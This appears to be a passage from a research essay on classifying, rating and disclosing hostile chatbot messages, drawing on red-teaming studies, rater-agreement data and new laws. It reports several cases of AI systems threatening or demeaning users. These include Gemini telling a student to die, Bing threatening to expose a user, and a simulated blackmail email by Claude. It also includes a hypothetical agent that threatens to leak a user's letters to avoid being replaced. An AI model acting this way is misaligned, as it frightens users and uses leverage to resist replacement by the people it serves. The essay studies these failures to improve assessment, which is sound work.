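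It isn't always clear whether the user or the chatbot initiated a harm. In one role-play, a user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head. Zhang and colleagues use this to illustrate the perpetrator role, which seems right, since the user had done nothing to invite violence. Von Hagen's case is harder to classify because his question to Bing raised the idea of harm but didn't ask it to threaten him. The researchers define and illustrate the four roles but don't count how often each occurs or test whether coders agree on them, so nobody knows how often coders would disagree.

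### Four additional fields

A taxonomy could add a category for threats that a system makes to its own user. That would help to count them, but it would leave stories, quoted letters and blackmail emails as muddled as before. A better change would be to keep the existing categories and record four more facts about each message:

- **Addressee:** the user, another real person, a character or nobody in particular.
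- **Apparent speaker:** the system in its own voice, a character it is playing, or someone it is quoting.
- **Capacity to act:** the tools, access and permissions the system had when it produced the message.
- **Reported effect:** what the recipient said they felt or did, and for how long, or a blank if nobody asked.

Four messages from earlier cases show the difference these would make.

| Message | Addressee | Apparent speaker | Capacity to act | Reported effect |
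|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's "Please die" | The user | The system | No evident means of harming him itself | Fear for more than a day, poor sleep |
| Bing's threat to expose von Hagen | The user | The system | Web search, but no evident way to publish | No sense of personal risk, some long-term worry |
| ChatGPT's line about keying a car | Another person in the dispute | A man in the dispute | None | None reported |
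| Claude's blackmail email | A fictional executive | The system | Could send email without approval, inside a simulation | None; the executive did not exist |

Several of these might get the same moderation label. With the extra fields, an assessor could find every case in which a system threatened its own user, or every threat from a system that could send email. The line about the car would stay in the record without looking like an attack on anyone.

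An assessor could usually identify the addressee and the apparent speaker from the conversation, but information about capacity to act would have to come from the developer or operator. Only the recipient can report the effect, and in most cases that field would be blank. A blank should mean that the effect is unknown, because otherwise an absence of complaints would start to look like evidence that hostile messages do no harm.

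AILuminate would also need to change its wording. Its rule against replies that enable, encourage or endorse threats could extend to replies that threaten the user. Insults need more care because some people enjoy rude chatbots and ask for them. Ghosh and colleagues already have a group of contextual hazards, such as sexual content, that a developer can leave out of a test when they don't apply to a product. Demeaning the user could join that group, so that it would count against a homework helper but not against a comedy program whose users had chosen to be mocked.

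New categories would achieve little without new test questions. To find messages like Gemini's, testers would have to run many ordinary requests, including long conversations, and check the replies for unprompted hostility. Such replies are presumably very rare, so even a large test might find none, and reports from real users would still be necessary.

### Objections to the fields

Reported effects are subjective, and two people can react to the same words in opposite ways. The Replika researchers had a similar problem with their first list of categories, which focused on outcomes such as emotional harm. When two of them used it to code 400 excerpts, they disagreed notably. They rebuilt the list around what the chatbot did, and agreement on the new categories reached at least 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The first list also fitted companion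 chatbots badly in other ways, so the focus on outcomes may not explain all of the disagreement.

This is a good reason not to let outsiders guess at the effect or to classify the message by it, but a weaker reason to leave the effect out. If a recipient says they slept badly for a week, the record of that statement is as factual as the transcript, even though another reader might have laughed. To classify the message, an assessor can ask what it would convey to a reasonable reader in that situation, much as courts do.

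Categories can also become too broad to be useful. In the Replika study, "harmful" behaviour ranges from encouraging suicide to claiming that the French Open is a golf tournament, so the total of more than 10,000 is hard to interpret. Automatic labelling may also have raised the total. Human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of 2,000 randomly sampled excerpts (22.7%), but the share was 29.3% in the full dataset, most of which only GPT-4o had labelled. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more broadly than the human coders did.

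A field for reported fear could have the same result if assessors counted every frightening message as a threat. Keeping the definition of a threat fixed would prevent this. Gemini's message would then count as hostile output that encourages self-harm, however frightened Reddy was. Assessors could count reports of fear separately to learn how many people a chatbot has frightened.

The objection about malice is harder to answer. If official records include a field for who seemed to be speaking, and researchers call chatbots perpetrators, people may come to believe that machines hate them. Chen and colleagues' companion video gives this some support, since it led people to see more of a mind in language models. People who already expect malice might then find the next hostile message more distressing.

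Careful wording can reduce this risk. "The reply addressed the user in the system's own voice" gives assessors all the information they need without implying a motive, whereas "perpetrator" suggests a crime. Wording matters most in public databases and news reports, since few users will see a tester's form. Leaving out the apparent speaker would not make people less likely to see malice. Reddy's sister called Gemini's message malicious without using a taxonomy. The omission would only make her complaint harder to distinguish from a report that someone had asked Gemini to write a cruel letter.

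## How red teams rate the severity of hostile outputs

A message's category shows only what kind of harm it could do, so developers also use a severity rating to score how bad that harm could be. These ratings help them decide which faults to fix first and whether a system is ready for release. Many come from red teams, testers who try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find its faults.

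### From a transcript to a score

Red teamers rate conversations on a scale, and the meaning of a rating depends on what the scale measures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early red-teaming, in which the company paid 324 American crowdworkers to get its models to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful").

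Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a second model to score how harmless a reply was. It then used this model to pick the least harmful of 16 candidate replies, or to train the chatbot itself. It used the ratings from 0 to 4 to compare chatbots. Workers reported success in about 35% of 38,961 attempts.

The scale measured the tester's success rather than anyone's distress. Anthropic deliberately let the workers define "harmful", and they often disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original tester was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester's ratings.

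Anthropic's researchers had a second model score every reply in a conversation, and they used the worst score for the whole conversation. The same method would work well for hostile messages, because an average would make one vicious reply among twenty polite ones look like a minor lapse.

### Who does the rating now

More recent research often uses programs to rate outputs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 39 used software classifiers, 35 used a language model as a judge and only 13 used human raters, with some papers combining methods. Most papers reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator judged successful. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

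Wan and colleagues then gave eight of these evaluators the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. A human rater judged 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's to be successful attacks, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The success rate depended on the cutoff as well. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels came from a single person, so they are a point of comparison rather than the correct answers.

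The evaluators disagreed partly because they measured different things. The simplest programs only searched for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a successful attack. They would count both "Please die" and a correct answer about grandparents as successes. An attack success rate also doesn't obviously apply to Gemini's message, because Reddy had not attacked the model.

Microsoft's red team does allow for users like Reddy. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe each test in terms of an "actor", who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. They write that if the same harmful content reaches both, the ordinary user's case is "probably worse". This judgement is based on experience rather than measurement, but a scale based on the tester's success can't express that difference.

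The team has also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. Testers held long conversations while playing someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. Microsoft was writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The drafts covered the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour by the chatbot, and possible harms to the user, separated by severity. A rating of those harms would describe what happens to the user, which the 2022 scale did not.

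Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that these harms are harder to grade than ordinary security flaws. An engineer can usually reproduce and explain a security flaw, but a tester who gets one cruel reply may not know why it appeared or how often the same prompt would produce another.

### What makes one harm worse than another

A scale of effects on users requires some idea of what makes an effect severe. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people to rank 20 kinds of online content by severity and explain their rankings. The content included bullying, credible threats of murder, and urging people to kill themselves. Forty of the participants were experts, mostly in content moderation and platform policy, and the rest were ordinary social media users.

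The researchers used the explanations to identify four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity. The study did not apply these dimensions to Gemini's message, but doing so shows what each would add to an assessment.

| Dimension | What participants considered | Gemini's message to Reddy |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether someone is the target, a viewer or the person responsible | Reddy was the target and his sister a viewer |
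| Intent | Whether the harm seemed deliberate | The wording seemed aimed at the reader |
| Agency | Whether the person harmed had chosen to take part | Reddy had asked a homework question |
| Experience | What the rater had lived through | A rater who has been suicidal might score it higher |
| Scale | How many people it harms at once, or how many attack one person | One reader, one chatbot |
| Urgency | How quickly somebody needs to respond | High if the reader is in crisis |
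| Vulnerability | How easily the target could come to harm | Varies with the reader |
| Sphere | Whether it happens in public or in private | Private until Reddy shared it |

Of the thirty-one participants who brought up perceived intent, thirteen thought the impact mattered more, particularly for serious outcomes such as physical harm. Eighteen thought a harmless intention mattered more, particularly in mild cases, such as parents posting a photo of a child in the bath. By that reasoning, a malfunction might excuse a rude reply but not a message telling someone to die.

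Participants disagreed more about agency. Most thought a harm was worse if the person had no choice about it. One expert ranked content encouraging self-harm lower because the reader still decides whether to act. On average, ordinary users ranked content promoting self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than industry experts did. Two testers could therefore score "Please die" very differently even if they agreed on its meaning.

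Participants' severity ratings did not depend on how often a kind of content appeared. They considered child exploitation far worse than spam, although spam is much more common. This is a good reason to record frequency separately from severity.

The framework gives assessors questions to ask but no way to score the answers. Scheuerman and colleagues didn't measure how much each dimension adds to severity, and their participants were thinking about content that people post, not messages from a chatbot.

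### Raters who disagree

Different raters give different scores even when the scale is well designed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains enough ratings to study this directly. American raters, chosen for a mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, judged 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the usual three to five.

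Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", and raters often disagreed about the same conversation. Some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic, and this doesn't establish that one group is stricter than another. The paper cites better evidence of group differences from Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters scored toxicity differently from raters in neither group. The problem also arises between countries. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a moderator in Hyderabad reviewing a post from Austin.

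A single summary figure can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose seven of ten raters give a message 1 out of 10 for distress and three give it 9. The average is 3.4, which is far from every rater's score, and a majority vote would produce a rating of mild. If the three high scores come from people who have been suicidal, those scores may matter most. Developers should therefore keep the whole spread of ratings, or at least report the share of raters who gave a high score.

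The DICES questions covered dangerous content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches, but did not directly measure how frightened a reader would be.

### Why testers may score too low or too high

A tester reads a hostile message under very different conditions from Reddy's. The tester may have spent an hour provoking the chatbot, expects it to be nasty, has read hundreds of similar replies and knows how the system works. Each of these could lead the tester to score the message's severity too low.

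There is some evidence that testers are less upset than users. Anthropic's crowdworkers received warnings, chose topics they could tolerate and generally enjoyed the work. But a tester who isn't upset may still judge correctly that a user would be. Ganguli and colleagues didn't compare the workers' scores with the reactions of unsuspecting users.

Long exposure to hostile outputs could lead testers to score messages too low if the work has numbed them, or too high if it has distressed them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teaming can harm testers' mental health, partly because they have to play malicious users repeatedly. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) draw similar lessons from content moderation in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*.

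Alarming words can also inflate the score of a harmless reply. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 replies from one model that the human rater had passed. Thirty-two of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons, so the tool was evidently reacting to the subject. It is less clear whether human testers make the same mistake, since gruesome wording had no detectable effect on severity ratings in the study of judges.

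| Possible error | What researchers have found | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Too low because the tester provoked the message | People consider harm less severe when the target chose to take part | Testers apply this to messages they provoked |
| Too low because the tester expected it | Warned testers reported little distress | They underestimate the distress of others |
| Too low because the tester reads many | Repeated exposure can harm testers' mental health | It lowers their scores |
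| Too low because the tester knows the system | Technology workers were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination | They also underrate its insults |
| Too high because the words are shocking | A moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned weapons | Human testers do the same |

In-house safety experts also rated the 350 DICES conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority of ordinary raters said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. This counts against the idea that professionals are generally too lenient. These experts write the rating guidelines and had not provoked the chatbot themselves, so they may differ from red-teamers. Even so, the result makes it risky to correct testers' scores upwards without first measuring the error.

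### Making a threat and posing one

Police and security services face a similar problem when they receive a frightening letter. Fein and colleagues distinguished between making a threat and posing one. The distinction matters because an investigator who waits for an explicit threat may miss the most dangerous person.

Investigators focus on behaviour. They find out whether the person has shown an interest in particular targets, followed or approached them, or practised with weapons. They then judge whether the person is moving towards an attack or away from one. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024) adds that attackers often tell the people around them what they intend.

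For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to this behaviour is its record of actions. An assessor can check whether it looked up the target's employer, drafted an email or tried to obtain a password. But a person usually takes days or weeks to prepare an attack, whereas an agent with the right permissions could threaten someone and act within seconds. An assessor who waited for signs of preparation might see none, so the agent's permissions matter even before it has done anything.

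Fein and colleagues also say an investigator should ask about the target's fear, separately from the suspect's capacity for violence. Chatbot assessors could likewise give each message two scores, one for the fear it could cause and one for the chatbot's capacity for violence.

### Two scores for three messages

The first score, from 0 to 10, measures distress to the recipient. It includes the risk that the message will lead the recipient to self-harm, because that risk, like distress, depends on the recipient. The second score, on the same scale, measures danger from the system's own actions. All the figures in this example are made up.

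- **The homework message.** A chatbot without any tools interrupts a student's homework to call them worthless and ask them to die. It gets 9 for distress and 0 for danger from action.
- **The role-play insult.** A user asks the same chatbot to play a rude pirate, and the pirate calls them a barnacle-brained coward. It gets 1 for distress and 0 for danger.
- **The mailbox threat.** An agent that manages a user's email learns that the user plans to replace it. It writes, politely, that it will forward their letters to recruiters to their manager unless they change their mind. It can send email without approval. The user takes the message for a glitch and is only moderately worried, so it gets 4 for distress and 8 for danger.

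A developer who wants one number has to combine the two scores somehow.

| Message | Distress | Danger from action | Average | Product | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework message | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Role-play insult | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mailbox threat | 4 | 8 | 6 | 32 | 8 |

Multiplying the two scores gives the worst result. It ranks the message asking a student to die level with a joke that the user requested, because a zero on either score makes the product zero. Averaging avoids that mistake, but a developer who investigates only messages scoring 5 or more will miss the message to the student. Taking the higher score puts that message first, ahead of an agent that could expose the user's letters at any moment.

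No formula can fix this, because the scores guide different decisions. Someone deciding which recipient to help first should start with the homework case, followed by the mailbox case and then the role-play case. Someone deciding which system to restrict first should start with the mailbox agent and remove its permission to send email. That person doesn't need to act on the other two messages.

A possible objection comes from early work at Anthropic, where Ganguli and colleagues tried rating separately how harmful and how "actionable" replies were, but saw no clear signal in either rating and didn't report the results. But their raters had only the conversation to judge from. An assessor can base the danger score on the system's permissions and its record of actions, which leaves much less to opinion. The distress score will remain harder to get right.

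When both problems need the same engineers, someone still has to choose which to prioritize. With two scores, they can at least see that they are weighing one person's distress against another person's exposure.

### Adding frequency

A very rare message can still reach many people. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chatbot produces something like the homework message once in every 50 million conversations, and that people hold a billion conversations with it each week:

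1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 20 messages a week

That is about 1,040 a year. If one in a hundred recipients were already considering suicide, the message would reach about ten such people a year.

A red team would almost certainly never see such a message. If every conversation carries the same small risk, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing it. Testers would need about 150 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding no such message in testing is therefore only weak evidence that the model can't produce one.

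Severity scores only put messages in order, so multiplying them by frequency does not give a meaningful total. Twenty homework messages with a distress score of 9 come to 180. If users also request a million pirate insults a week, each with a score of 1, the insults come to 1,000,000 and appear to be by far the bigger problem. But the scale does not imply that nine mild annoyances equal one message asking a user to die. A developer can avoid this error by reporting how many messages occur at each level of severity.

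### Simulated vulnerable users

Testers can't ethically send hostile messages to people in crisis, but they can simulate such people. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) did this in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They started with 18 reported cases in which conversations with AI had apparently contributed to serious harm, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They combined each case with 24 demographic profiles and wrote five variations for each combination, which made 2,160 scenarios.

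GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, with signs of distress that grew stronger over the conversation. The researchers fed these messages one at a time to four models. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It judged that about 37% of the replies made further harm more likely.

The models tended to handle obvious crises better than early warning signs. GPT-5's replies were helpful 76% of the time in the first stage of distress and 93% in the fourth. A tester who tried only openly suicidal messages would have missed this difference.

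For hostile messages, the method has several weaknesses:

- The users' messages were fixed, so a simulated user couldn't react. If a chatbot told them to die, they would carry on with the script.
- The judge saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. It could mistake a requested insult for an attack, or miss a cruel reference to something the user had confessed.
- The judge also knew the harmful outcome that the scenario was meant to lead to, which may have made it readier to find harm.
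- Its three options put a vicious attack in the same class as a failure to notice distress.
- The models ran without the hidden instructions that companies normally add, so the results don't describe finished products.

One team member with a background in psychology checked a sample of the scenarios for plausibility, but the results included no measure of real people's distress. Tests with simulated users can show what a chatbot says to someone who appears vulnerable, but they can't measure how much its words would hurt a person.

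Testers would also need different scripts to test for a message like Gemini's. The simulated users told the chatbot about their distress, whereas the reader Reddy worried about might have asked only about homework. Testers could give a simulated user a history of suicidal thoughts that the user never mentions. The chatbot would reply as it would to anyone else, but the assessor would have to score each reply with that user in mind.

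### Checking testers' scores against recipients' distress

To find out whether testers score too low, researchers would have to compare testers' ratings with recipients' ratings of the same messages. A developer could ask users for permission to contact them about unusual replies. When software detected an apparently hostile reply, the developer would offer the recipient support and then ask them to rate their distress from 0 to 10 at the time, the next day and a week later. This study would include people who would never have complained, so it would be less biased towards the most upset users than a study of complaints. It would miss hostile replies that the software failed to detect.

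Testers would then rate the same conversations, with names removed, by estimating the recipient's distress on the same scale. They would not see the recipient's answers. Researchers could fit a line to the pairs of scores:

recipient's distress = *a* + *b* × tester's estimate

If *a* were 2 and *b* were 1, testers would underestimate recipients' distress by about two points across the scale, and the developer could add two to each estimate. If *b* were 0.5, recipients' distress would rise only half a point for each point in the testers' estimates, so testers would exaggerate the differences between messages. If the points were scattered widely around the line, no correction would make an individual tester's score reliable, and the developer would need more raters or different ones.

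The same study could test the suspected causes of error by assigning conditions at random. Some testers would read a message at the start of a shift and others after a hundred similar ones. Some would be told that the user had provoked the chatbot, and others that the message came without warning. If the groups scored the same message differently, researchers would know that the condition had affected the testers, and they could check which group's scores were closer to the recipients' own ratings.

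The main difficulty would be sample size. At 20 messages a week, with three in ten recipients agreeing to answer, a year would yield about 310 responses. That may be enough to detect an average error of a point or two, but it is probably not enough to measure the error separately for people with a history of suicidal thoughts. Several developers could pool their cases if they asked recipients the same questions and used the same scale.

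## What disclosure does before and after a hostile message

A severity score helps a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't help the person who has just read a cruel message. Disclosure might, depending on what the developer discloses and when. The developer can give users a notice that they are talking to an AI, normally before anything has gone wrong. It can give an explanation to someone who has received a hostile message. It can also report to regulators and the public how often such messages occur and what effects they have. Lawmakers have mostly focused on notices, although Reddy, Roose and von Hagen all knew that they were using a chatbot.

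### What the law requires

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whose current text appears in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Companies must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this would already be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The information must be clear and must arrive no later than the first interaction.

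This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act shortly before then, but the only paragraph of Article 50 it replaced concerns codes of practice. The amendment also gave companies with existing products four extra months to add machine-readable marks to generated content, but it did not delay the separate duty to notify users.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail, though they aren't binding. Under the guidelines, it isn't enough to disclose the AI in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or mention that it "uses LLMs". A chatbot should also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. Day, the research chatbot that denied being an AI when someone asked how it could eat pizza, would have fallen short of this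 guidance if it had been a commercial product.

The guidelines also cover agents, which should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Knowing whom an agent is acting for could help someone in Scott Shambaugh's position. The operator of the agent that attacked him came forward only anonymously, so Shambaugh had nobody he could hold responsible.

California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, and suggest taking a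 break. In September 2026, California passed further laws to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

New York went beyond notices in October 2026, when it banned twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for users under 18. These include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it also protects anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, and it covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, whether or not the company markets them as companions.

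| Law | What users must be told, or not told | What follows a hostile message |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No duty to explain it |
| California, SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is an AI, if they might think otherwise or are known to be minors | No duty to explain it; a crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| New York, from January 2027 | Not that the chatbot is human, if they are minors or of unchecked age | A penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, if the message counts as a banned feature |

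None of these laws fits Gemini's message well. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which would plausibly include "Please die", but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as a companion. The law's referral requirement depends on what the user writes, and Reddy had written about grandparents. New York's definition is broad enough to cover a homework helper, but the law bans "design features", and a company could argue that a single unintended reply isn't one.

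The Commission says the EU notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and judge how far to trust it. These aims address the risk that people believe a chatbot too readily, which is a separate issue from whether the notice also makes them less afraid of it.

### Does knowing help?

If it does, readers should find a menacing line less disturbing when they know that a machine produced it. Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023) came close to testing this in *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*. They showed 914 people in the United States three text conversations between a user, Casey, and a character called Neo. In one, Neo told Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you." When Casey objected that they were far apart, Neo insisted that they were very close, all the time.

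All five groups saw the same conversations. One group had read that Neo was a friend Casey met in a chatroom. The other four knew that Neo was an AI, introduced either as an "AI friend" or as a chatbot app. Two of these four also read an explanation of how Neo worked. Neo had learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to appear together, and this let it mimic human conversation. It stored facts about users, such as their hobbies, but did not collect their phone location or anything from their social network accounts.

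Participants then rated their agreement with several statements about Neo, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). The creepiness statements included "I feel that Neo has some bad intentions." The agency statements were about whether Neo seemed to have opinions, or to talk to Casey because it wanted to.

| What participants had read | Creepiness | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Neo is a human friend | 2.65 | 3.39 |
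| Neo is an AI friend | 2.63 | 3.25 |
| Neo is a chatbot app | 2.63 | 3.25 |
| Neo is an AI friend, with an explanation | 2.46 | 3.21 |
| Neo is a chatbot app, with an explanation | 2.56 | 3.33 |

The first three rows come closest to testing a legal notice. Knowing that Neo was an AI, without any explanation, lowered the average creepiness rating by only 0.02 points. The explanation lowered it by about 0.12 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and accounted for about 1% of the variation once other factors were set aside. Suspicion of malice fell by even less. The explanation had no detectable effect on agency ratings, which averaged above 3 in every group, so participants tended to agree that Neo seemed to have a will of its own.

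Even the small effect on creepiness is uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested four main outcomes, and the three significant results had *p* values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would pass a standard correction for four tests, which requires a value below 0.0125. The explanation also combined an account of how Neo learned language with a promise not to collect location data. Two of the three statements about malice concerned stalking and being watched, so the promise may have reassured people more than the account did.

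The sample was also unusual, since more than half of the participants said they worked in computing or AI. People who claimed to know more about AI found Neo much creepier, but also more appealing, more socially intelligent and more like an agent. They may have been more willing to agree with any statement. All of the participants watched someone else's conversation, in which Neo was unsettling but not hostile.

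Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work also left people's views of the models' minds roughly unchanged. So two experiments that gave people different explanations found no sign that a short lesson makes a chatbot seem less like an agent.

### Labels on warm and cold messages

An AI label might instead change how much a message reveals about its sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested this in two studies with 399 people (*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, 2025). Participants imagined they had organised a neighbourhood event with a friend, John, and then read a message from him. Half saw a label at the end stating that John had written parts of it with AI.

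The first study measured how strongly a message suggested a warm or a cold sender. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write it, then did the same for a cold person. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. If a participant gave 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the participant thought a warm person and a cold person were equally likely to write the message.

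John's apology scored 0.75 without the disclosure label and 0.50 with it, while a message in which he blamed the participant scored 0.39 without it and 0.50 with it. When the label was present, readers seemed unable to tell from either message what John was like. However, the change for the blaming message was not statistically significant on its own.

In the second study, participants rated John's warmth directly, on a 7-point scale.

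| Message | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made the kind messages seem less kind. The unkind ones seemed slightly less unkind with the label, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels weaken what readers infer about the sender from a message, but the evidence for this is much weaker for unkind messages than for kind ones.

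The labels also concerned a human friend who had used AI. Readers could excuse John because the software might have chosen the harsh words. Gemini's message had no human sender, so excusing the sender would mean excusing the software itself. These results may be more useful for thinking about apologies, because users may give little credit to a company's chatbot when it apologizes for an insult.

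Knowing that they are dealing with a machine can affect what people do more than how they feel. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 3,552 people play two-player games. People cooperated less once they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. This fits the earlier finding that people retaliate less against machines and make less effort to please them. A notice may therefore change how considerately people treat a chatbot while having little effect on how its words make them feel.

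### Why a correct belief may not be enough

In one visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. Measuring the lines corrects the viewer's belief, but one still looks longer. If part of the reaction to a hostile message is automatic in the same way, a notice could fully inform the recipient without changing that part. In a study by Zadro and colleagues, players excluded from a game of catch felt hurt even when they knew that the others were following a script.

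The comparison has limits. The illusion works on nearly everybody, but the politeness effect failed to replicate, so some social reactions to machines may be weaker than the illusion or easier to unlearn. Knowledge may also reduce fear more than it reduces hurt, because fear depends partly on what a person expects to happen.

Users read a notice when they open the program and have no reason to think about it then. A hostile message may arrive an hour later, when they are concentrating on something else. To benefit from the notice, they have to recall it and apply it while alarmed.

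A notice identifies the sender as an AI, but a frightened person also wants to know whether the message was aimed at them, whether the system can act on it, and whether it will happen again. Von Hagen told TIME that he felt safe because the chatbot's capabilities were limited. Knowing it was a chatbot would not have been enough, since a chatbot with an email account could have done what Bing threatened.

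### Reminders

Regulators can require repeated notices in case users forget the first one. The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but thinks periodic reminders are probably necessary in riskier ones, such as those involving children, people in emotional distress or users who might become attached to an AI companion. It also warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often, which designers call "banner blindness".

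Reminders sent at fixed intervals can appear long after a hostile message. If the message arrives at a random moment between two reminders three hours apart, the chance that the next reminder appears within ten minutes is 10 ÷ 180, or one in eighteen. On average, the reader would wait an hour and a half. By then, a reader like Reddy would probably have closed the program.

Reminders may also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. A lonely person may know that a chatbot is a machine and talk to it because nobody else is available. If a banner announces that the chatbot isn't human while they are describing a bereavement, they may take it to mean that no one is listening. Some might feel rejected or foolish and end a conversation that was helping them. The robot that told people it didn't want to play with them again lowered their self-esteem, and a badly timed reminder could feel similar,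 although nobody intends it as a rejection.

Supporters of reminders can reply that they may prevent later dependence, even if they cause discomfort at first. A user who stays aware that a companion is software might keep up with friends, or be less devastated if it sends cruel messages after an update. Reminders could both cause discomfort and prevent dependence, perhaps in different people. Researchers could compare these effects by assigning volunteers to regular reminders, a single notice or reminders only when they seem confused, then measuring loneliness, time with other people and chatbot use over several months.

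It is better to show a disclosure message right after a chatbot's hostile reply than after three hours have passed. The European Commission's phrase "context-aware disclosures" is broad enough to include this. But the message would have to do more than repeat that the chatbot is an AI, since the reader already knows that and is frightened anyway.

### Google's explanation

Google gave an explanation of this kind after Gemini's message to Reddy, though it gave it to CBS News. It said that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It also said that the reply had violated its policies and that the company had taken action to prevent similar ones.

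Google's statement called the message nonsense, which implies that it wasn't meant to hurt anybody. A reader who believes this may start to see the message as an accident, and accidental harm tends to hurt a little less. Google also acknowledged that the reply was unacceptable, which was better than saying only that its models were unpredictable.

However, "non-sensical" is a bad description of the reply. It made no sense as an answer to a question about grandparents, but every sentence in it was clear. A frightened reader has understood the words correctly and may feel that the company is correcting them for it. Google's statement also did not address the Reddys' worry that such a message might reach someone considering self-harm.

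"Sometimes" may also be less comforting than it sounds. Readers can infer from it that the fault was a known kind, but also that it could happen again at any time. People saw more of a mind in gadgets and robots they couldn't predict, so stressing that a model is erratic could make it seem more wilful to some people. This is speculation. It would still have been false to tell people that the fault could never recur.

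Google promised action but gave nobody a way to check it. It did not say what counted as a similar reply, how often such replies had occurred or what it had changed. Reddy could not have learned from the statement whether Gemini had reacted to something he wrote or could act against him. The statement contained no apology to him or offer of help.

Google may not have known why the reply appeared, since the cause of a single cruel reply is hard to trace. A company in that position can still disclose what it knows, including which tools the chatbot had and whether a person saw the message before the user did.

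### Comparing wordings

An explanation can address different worries, and the evidence for each is thin.

| Approach | Example | Worry it addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You are talking to an AI." | Whether a person wrote it | Neo seemed about as creepy as an AI as it did as a human |
| Malfunction | "This was a non-sensical response." | Whether it was deliberate | Unintended harm hurts slightly less when people cause it |
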